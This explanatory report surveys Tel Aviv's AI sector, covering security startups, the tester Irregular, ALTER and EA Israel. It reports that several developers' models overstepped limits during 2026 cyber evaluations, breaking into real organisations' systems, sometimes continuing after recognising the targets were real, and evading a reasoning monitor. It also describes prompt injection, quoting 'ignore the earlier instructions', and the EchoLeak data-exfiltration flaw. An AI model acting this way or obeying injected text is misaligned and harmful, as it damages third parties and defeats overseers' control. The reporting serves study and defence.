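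Google Research in Tel Aviv led much of the company's work on flood forecasting. Its model learns how weather, soil and terrain affect rivers with gauges, then predicts floods on rivers without them. Google now offers these forecasts in about 100 countries. Yossi Matias, who set up Google's research center in Israel, helped invent speculative decoding, which makes language models faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than generating them one by one. If the small model gave a token a probability of 60% and the large one gave it 30%, the system keeps it half the time. When it rejects a token, it draws another in a way that corrects for the difference, so the output follows exactly the same probabilities as the large model's. Google's biggest recent expansion in Tel Aviv was its purchase of Wiz, which develops its products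 there.

Researchers at the Tel Aviv branch of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, worked with colleagues in Paris on MusicGen, a model released in 2023 that turns written descriptions into music. It predicts pieces of compressed sound much as a language model predicts words. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, including some at FAIR, but it isn't clear how many were in Israel.

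Microsoft's main Israeli center is in Herzliya, just north of Tel Aviv, and much of its work is on security. It grew partly through acquisitions, including the 2015 purchase of Adallom, whose software for monitoring a company's use of cloud services became part of Microsoft Defender.

Nvidia has the largest presence, with about 5,000 employees in Israel. Much of it comes from Mellanox, which Nvidia agreed to buy for $6.9 billion in 2019. Mellanox's networking equipment connects thousands of GPUs so they can train one model together. Nvidia also has a research lab in Tel Aviv, which worked with Tel Aviv University on textual inversion, a method that teaches an image generator a new "word" for an object from a few photographs. But Mellanox was based in the north, and in December 2025 Nvidia chose Kiryat Tivon, near Haifa, for a campus that could hold 10,000 people, so most of Nvidia's growth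 may happen outside Tel Aviv.

In January 2026 Apple bought Q.ai, which Startup Genome describes as a Tel Aviv company, for nearly $2 billion. Q.ai works on recognizing whispered speech, including from small movements of the face. Its founder, Aviad Maizels, also sold PrimeSense to Apple in 2013. PrimeSense's 3D sensors were a forerunner of the iPhone's face recognition.

### Security for companies that use language models

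The city's security startups sell to companies that use AI built elsewhere. Data leakage is one of these companies' worries. An employee who pastes a customer list into a public chatbot sends it outside the company, possibly to a service that stores it or trains on it. An internal assistant can also leak data, for example by answering a junior employee's question with figures from a confidential salary file.

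The other worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of tokens, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other content. If a web page contains the sentence "ignore the earlier instructions", the model may follow it. The risk is greater for an agent that can send email or change files.

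Researchers at Aim Security, one of the Tel Aviv startups, found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without anyone clicking on anything. SecurityWeek described the flaw, called EchoLeak, as the first publicly cataloged "zero-click" AI vulnerability in the product. Microsoft fixed it in 2025.

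A typical defense puts another program between employees and the model. The program first detects which AI tools employees use, including unapproved ones. It then checks each prompt for personal data, passwords or signs of an attack, and can remove the sensitive part or block the request. It runs similar checks on the model's reply. Prompt Security built a product like this, according to CTech's *SentinelOne buys two-year-old GenAI cyber startup Prompt for $250M*.

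Many companies use a second language model to do the checking, which is expensive. SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which Lasso sends most traffic through a small program that runs on ordinary processors. The company measured the program's decision time at under five milliseconds. Only the few cases that need judgment go to a language model, which compares them with a policy written in plain language.

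Lasso handles billions of requests and actions a month. At that volume, a filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless requests would interrupt a million of them for every billion it checked. Filters also miss attacks. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted to them, and most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. These products can reduce the number of leaks and successful attacks, but they don't make it safe to give an agent access to everything.

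Zenity focuses on what AI agents do. For example, an agent with permission to read invoices and send email might read a malicious web page and then try to email every invoice to an unknown address. Each action might be allowed individually, so Zenity's software tries to judge an action's purpose before the agent takes it, and can change or block the action. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that earlier waves of AI security had started with models and prompts, and that putting the agent at the center was new.

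By December 2026 two of the four companies had been through a sale and two were still independent:

| Company | Outcome | Price or latest round | Founders' military background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne bought it, September 2025 | About $180 million | Unit 8200 |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks bought it, September 2025 | Estimates of $300–375 million | Unit 8200 |
| Lasso Security | Independent | Raised $30 million, September 2026 | Not documented |
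| Zenity | Independent | Raised $125 million, August 2026 | Unit 8200 |

The price for Prompt Security comes from SentinelOne's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator. CTech had estimated $250 million and Globes $300 million. Retention pay for employees may explain the gap, but it is still a reason for caution about Aim's price, because there is no such filing for that deal. CTech's *Cyber unicorn Cato acquires Aim Security for $350 million* estimated $300–350 million, while Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* cited a PitchBook estimate of $375 million. Even at the lowest figures, the buyers paid about eight times what Prompt Security had raised and more than ten times what Aim had.

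Zenity has kept growing without being acquired. Kliger said in CTech's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C* that the company has tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue, which tripled in each of the past two years. About 150 of its 230 employees work in Israel. But it has more and more competitors. CTech's *Full list of Israeli high-tech funding rounds in 2026* (2026) includes Bay, Neo Security and Arrakis Security, which all raised money that year to control what companies' AI agents do. These firms protect businesses that use AI, whereas Irregular, another Tel Aviv company, tests frontier models for their developers.

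### What the sales take away and leave behind

Critics of this approach worry that Israel gives up control of its best technology. An opinion article in The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, argues that control over strategic technologies lets the country negotiate from strength. For example, Nvidia, which sells most GPUs, now owns Run:ai, whose software helps customers manage with fewer of them. According to Calcalist, Run:ai's founders planned to expand in Israel and stay independent enough to work with other companies, but Nvidia can change those plans.

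Early sales may also prevent large companies from forming. Tel Aviv startups that sold or listed between 2021 and 2025 were 7.5 years old on average, compared with 11.1 worldwide, according to Startup Genome. Aim had 30 or 40 employees when Cato bought it. Cato, founded in 2015, had 1,400, half of them in Israel. Few startups would ever reach Cato's size, so a quick sale is often sensible for the founders, even if the country would gain more from the rare startup that reached it.

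Foreign research centers also compete with local companies for staff. The average software engineer in Tel Aviv earns $108,000 a year, twice the global average in Startup Genome's data. Salaries this high make it harder for young companies to hire engineers.

Defenders reply that the money and people mostly stay in Israel, but the claim about money is doubtful. The Innovation Authority puts mergers and acquisitions of Israeli high-tech companies at $82 billion in 2025, more than five times the year's venture investment. But foreign investors supply most of these companies' capital, so presumably much of the $82 billion went back abroad.

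The argument about people is stronger, because several founders worked at foreign companies before starting their own. Dar worked for Anobit, an Israeli chip startup, and stayed for years after Apple bought it, according to Globes' *Inside the Tel Aviv AI startup acquired by Nvidia* (2024). He then co-founded Run:ai. Assaf Rappaport sold Adallom to Microsoft, ran Microsoft's Israeli research center and left to start Wiz with colleagues. In 2026 he invested in Bay. CTech's funding list includes June AI, whose founders sold an earlier company to Salesforce and spent five years there. Zenity's founders worked together at Microsoft.

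These examples show that acquisitions can produce new founders, but not how often. People who moved to California or stayed in a comfortable job don't appear on a list of new Israeli startups. Nobody seems to have published a study of how many acquired teams are still in Israel after five years, which would be the most useful evidence for either side.

An earlier sale would probably have kept more jobs in Israel at companies like Hailo and AI21. Hailo wanted to list on the stock market but ended up selling cheaply. AI21 lost most of its staff after Nvidia and then Nebius decided not to buy it.

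Founders can also get their experience at Israeli-owned companies. Both founders of Prompt Security had worked at Check Point, a Tel Aviv security company that has been publicly traded since 1996 and is still independent. Shlomo Kramer, one of Check Point's founders, later started Cato, which could afford to buy Aim and keep it Israeli-owned.

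## Turning security and research talent to AI safety: Irregular, ALTER and EA Israel

EA Israel is the country's national effective altruism group. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and AI safety is one of its main causes. The group describes Israel's talent as exceptional but says that "not enough of it is directed" at the world's most pressing problems. Organizers of AI security programs say that people who can attack and defend computer systems already have skills that AI safety needs. Developers have to stop thieves from copying a new model, keep it away from outside systems during tests, and find out whether it could help criminals attack a hospital. Many people in Tel Aviv do similar work for banks and software companies.

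### Irregular

Irregular has tested this idea as a business. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Their backgrounds include Units 81 and 8200, and both are former world debating champions, according to Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta’s models*. That year they offered to work on the leading developers' hardest security problems before charging anything. Irregular now gets access to models before release. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* lists OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models whose testing Irregular has influenced. The British government is also a customer.

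In September 2025, Irregular announced that it had raised about $80 million in a round led by Sequoia and Redpoint, at a reported valuation of $450 million. It became profitable the same year.

Many of Irregular's evaluations are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to find secret information on another machine. One scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data. The model must study the company's systems, gain access, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular usually has two or three days to run thousands of these simulations, on both the new model and an older one for comparison. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* adds that some tasks are impossible, and that in those cases Irregular scores the techniques the model tries.

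Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to learn what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. The test environment is then the main barrier between the model and real systems.

### The 2026 incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was separate from Irregular's tests, but it prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, all involving Irregular's test environments, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company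 knew.

In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognized that the company was real and continued. In the second case, another model, Mythos 5, affected 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company it had not targeted. The third case involved an internal research model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

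The review had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth case in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A test environment built by Irregular had therefore been open to the internet about six months before anyone noticed the problem.

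Three more developers reported similar incidents:

| Developer | Made public in 2026 | What its models reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30, with a fourth case later | Three organizations, plus the outside systems in the fourth case |
| OpenAI | August 4 | A real website |
| Meta | August 5 | One outside organization |
| Google | September 18 | Three companies |

OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had also mistaken a real website for the fictional target of the same name. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identified Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter questioning the company's safeguards. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models reached the three companies in May and stopped when they recognized that the targets were real.

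Constantin (2026) pointed out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the developers' announcements came out over seven weeks, although Irregular had told them in late July. Google had thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Gilad (2026) argued in *ה-Ai ברח מהמעבדה של חברה ישראלית. מי אשם?* that without binding standards, the companies decide for themselves when and what to report.

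### Irregular's explanation and its critics

In mid-August, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which attributes all the disclosures to one issue in a single scenario. Its engineers had chosen a company name they thought was fictional, but it matched a real domain. Problems occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make.

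That last difficulty is real, but rare failures can still do harm. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, harmed several organizations. A tester that runs thousands of simulations on every new model should expect rare failures.

The claim about a single scenario is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which gives a different scenario for each of the first three incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. Irregular gave no total count and no dates for its improvements, and Woodward complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec said that monitoring models was essentially the job Irregular was supposed to be doing.

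Irregular learned of its problem from a customer, while the UK's AI Security Institute detected a similar one through its own monitoring. In July, models went beyond the permitted targets in one of the institute's tests, which deliberately allowed internet access. The monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute then published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection.

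Irregular's customers were at fault too. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, was surprised that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not monitored their models in real time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Anthropic acknowledged that either side could have caught the open connection by checking it before the tests. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

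Irregular fixed the known faults and cut off internet access for all models under test until it had a better way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also promised a white paper on safe testing, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper doesn't seem to have come out by early December 2026.

The incidents don't seem to have hurt the business. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo said the company had lost no clients and had grown to 50 employees. A day later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks were leading a new round, not yet final, at more than three times the previous valuation. This shows strong demand for testing but is weak evidence that customers are happy with the quality, because very few organizations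 can do this work and a developer that dropped Irregular would have trouble replacing it.

### Is AI security enough?

People who work on alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, can object that Irregular works on a different problem. A sealed test environment limits what a model can reach but doesn't change what it tries to do. A developer could have excellent security and still release a model that deceives its users.

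The usual reply is that security is a precondition for alignment. Researchers can't safely study a dangerous model if it can reach the internet. Thieves who copy a well-behaved model can retrain it to behave badly, so aligning a model is of limited use if nobody protects it.

The incidents offer some support to both sides. At first Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and Irregular wrote that they revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behavior. Anthropic changed its mind after a longer investigation, which found that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

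The researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

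So the security explanation was right about what would have prevented the incidents, but it left out a problem with the models. A better-sealed environment would have protected the outside companies, but Anthropic might then not have learned how Mythos 5 behaved when it had evidence that its targets were real.

Many of the remedies still require security specialists. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for outside testers to block internet access by default, verify the block before every evaluation, and monitor the model while it works. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. They should also check that each task has a solution, because a model with no permitted way to succeed is more likely to try one that isn't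 permitted. This check could conflict with Irregular's use of impossible tasks.

A Unit 8200 veteran could do most of this without any background in alignment. But the unit's training doesn't obviously provide the research skills needed to explain why Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence, or to train a model that wouldn't dismiss it.

### ALTER and research on oversight

Much of Israel's nonprofit work on these questions is done through ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, which David Manheim founded. Among other subjects, ALTER studies what companies and regulators should mean when they promise "human oversight" of AI. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), Manheim and Aidan Homewood distinguished control, which acts before or during an operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which sets policy or reviews what happened afterward. A person who can stop a bank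 transfer before it goes through has control, while an auditor who reads the records a month later provides oversight. By this standard, a developer that only samples transcripts after a hacking test has some oversight but little control.

Manheim and other colleagues also proposed standards boards for AI audits in 2024. They worried that a fixed checklist would go out of date as models changed, so they wanted a permanent body to keep revising what auditors test and how. These proposals have no force unless a government or a developer adopts them, but shared standards could reduce problems like the confusion between Irregular and its customers over test procedures.

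ALTER also organized the AI Safety Israel Conference at the Technion in Haifa in October 2022. The same year, it announced a prize of at least $50,000 for contributions to the research agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who directs its AI research.

### Kosoy's mathematical approach

Kosoy leads CoRAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, a small team that wants to prove mathematically that an AI system of a certain design would be safe. Tests can't establish this for a system much more capable than its testers, because the system might behave well only while someone is watching. A proof would cover situations nobody had tested, as long as its assumptions held.

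One obstacle is that standard theories of learning often assume the learner's hypotheses include the true one. A real AI system is part of the world and much smaller than it, so it can't store a complete description of the world. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism" to address this problem. In their theory, a hypothesis can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open, so it is represented by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent evaluates each action by its expected value under the least favorable distribution in the set, then chooses the action with the highest such value.

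Suppose an agent can take a sure $4 or a bet that pays $10 if a machine shows a red light. The agent knows only that the chance of red is between 30% and 80%, so the bet is worth between $3 and $8 on average. It values the bet at the lower figure, $3, and takes the $4. An ordinary Bayesian agent that settled on the middle of the range, 55%, would value the bet at $5.50 and take it.

This caution would be useless if the agent never learned. Kosoy's team therefore tries to prove limits on "regret", the gap between what the agent earns over time and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the average regret per decision shrinks toward zero. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves such a limit for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose outcomes it can only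 partly predict.

The long-term plan is for an AI system to identify its users among the agents in its model of the physical world, infer from their behavior what they want, and act on that. Each step needs precise definitions, including one of what makes something an agent.

One objection to Kosoy's theory is that nobody knows how to turn it into a system that could compete with the huge networks developers train as language models. It may also arrive too late if AI keeps advancing at its present speed. Supporters can answer that existing methods still leave developers guessing about what their models will do, and that a different approach is worth a small team's effort. Both points seem fair, but there is little evidence yet that the theory has changed how anyone builds a leading model.

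### Safety-related research at Tel Aviv University

Mor Geva works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In 2021, Geva and colleagues examined the feed-forward layers of a language model, which hold most of its parameters. They found that these layers behave like a memory made of paired keys and values. Each key responds to a pattern in the text, such as a mention of television shows, and its value makes certain next words more likely. People reviewed the 25 pieces of text that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly chosen keys, and found at least one recognizable pattern for every key.

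Developers could use this kind of knowledge to remove dangerous information from a model. In 2025 Geva's group published a method that finds the parts of a model's parameters that encode a concept and edits them directly. It reduced accuracy on questions about the chosen concept to as little as 7.7%. The hope is to remove knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, for example, which would be safer than leaving it in place and training the model to refuse. But removing one concept is much easier than understanding a whole decision, such as Mythos 5's decision to continue.

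Or Zamir, also at the university, works on watermarks that identify text written by AI. In a 2023 paper with Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, Zamir described one that readers can't detect without a secret key. A language model's output can be written as a series of zeros and ones. For each digit, the model gives the probability of a one, and the computer normally draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes a one if that number is no larger than the probability. With the watermark, the computer instead calculates the number from the secret key and earlier text. The number looks random to anyone without the key, so the text reads the same as it would without the watermark.

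Someone with the key can recompute every *u* and score each digit, giving a one ln(1/*u*) and a zero ln(1/(1 − *u*)). Ordinary text scores 1 per digit on average. Marked text scores more, because ones tend to go with small *u* and zeros with large *u*. If both digits were equally likely, the average is about 1.69. Over 1,000 such digits, marked text would score about 1,690 and ordinary text about 1,000, with chance variation of about 32. The method can't mark completely predictable text, and a person who rewrites the text thoroughly enough can remove the mark.

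This could help trace scams or fake news articles to a particular model if its developer cooperated, but it wouldn't work for models whose developers don't use a watermark.

### The community

EA Israel is the main organization trying to move more people into such work. It has the equivalent of 2.3 full-time employees and an annual budget of about $220,000. Irregular's 2025 funding was more than 360 times that budget. Only part of EA Israel's effort goes to AI safety, because it also works on causes such as global poverty and animal welfare.

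EA Israel's January 2026 summit drew 220 people. Only 51 answered the survey afterward, and people who liked the event were probably more willing to reply. Attendance is also a poor measure of whether people change careers. None of the individual career outcomes EA Israel lists is a move into AI safety. The list may leave out some people who made that move, but EA Israel considers AI safety a priority and would have good reason to include them.

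Programs for people with technical backgrounds may do better because the career change is smaller. The Heron fellowship is for people who want to work on AI security, and the AI Security Forum met in Tel Aviv in December 2025. An engineer who defends cloud systems could move to protecting or testing AI models without starting a second degree. The best measure of these programs would be how many participants still work in the field a year or two later.

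Tel Aviv also has informal meetups for readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI where Kosoy publishes much of the CoRAL research. They are useful mainly for meeting people with the same interests. A shared workplace would bring these people together more often, and in 2022 ALTER planned to share EA Israel's office. There seems to be no public record of whether it did, or of a coworking space for AI safety in the city today.
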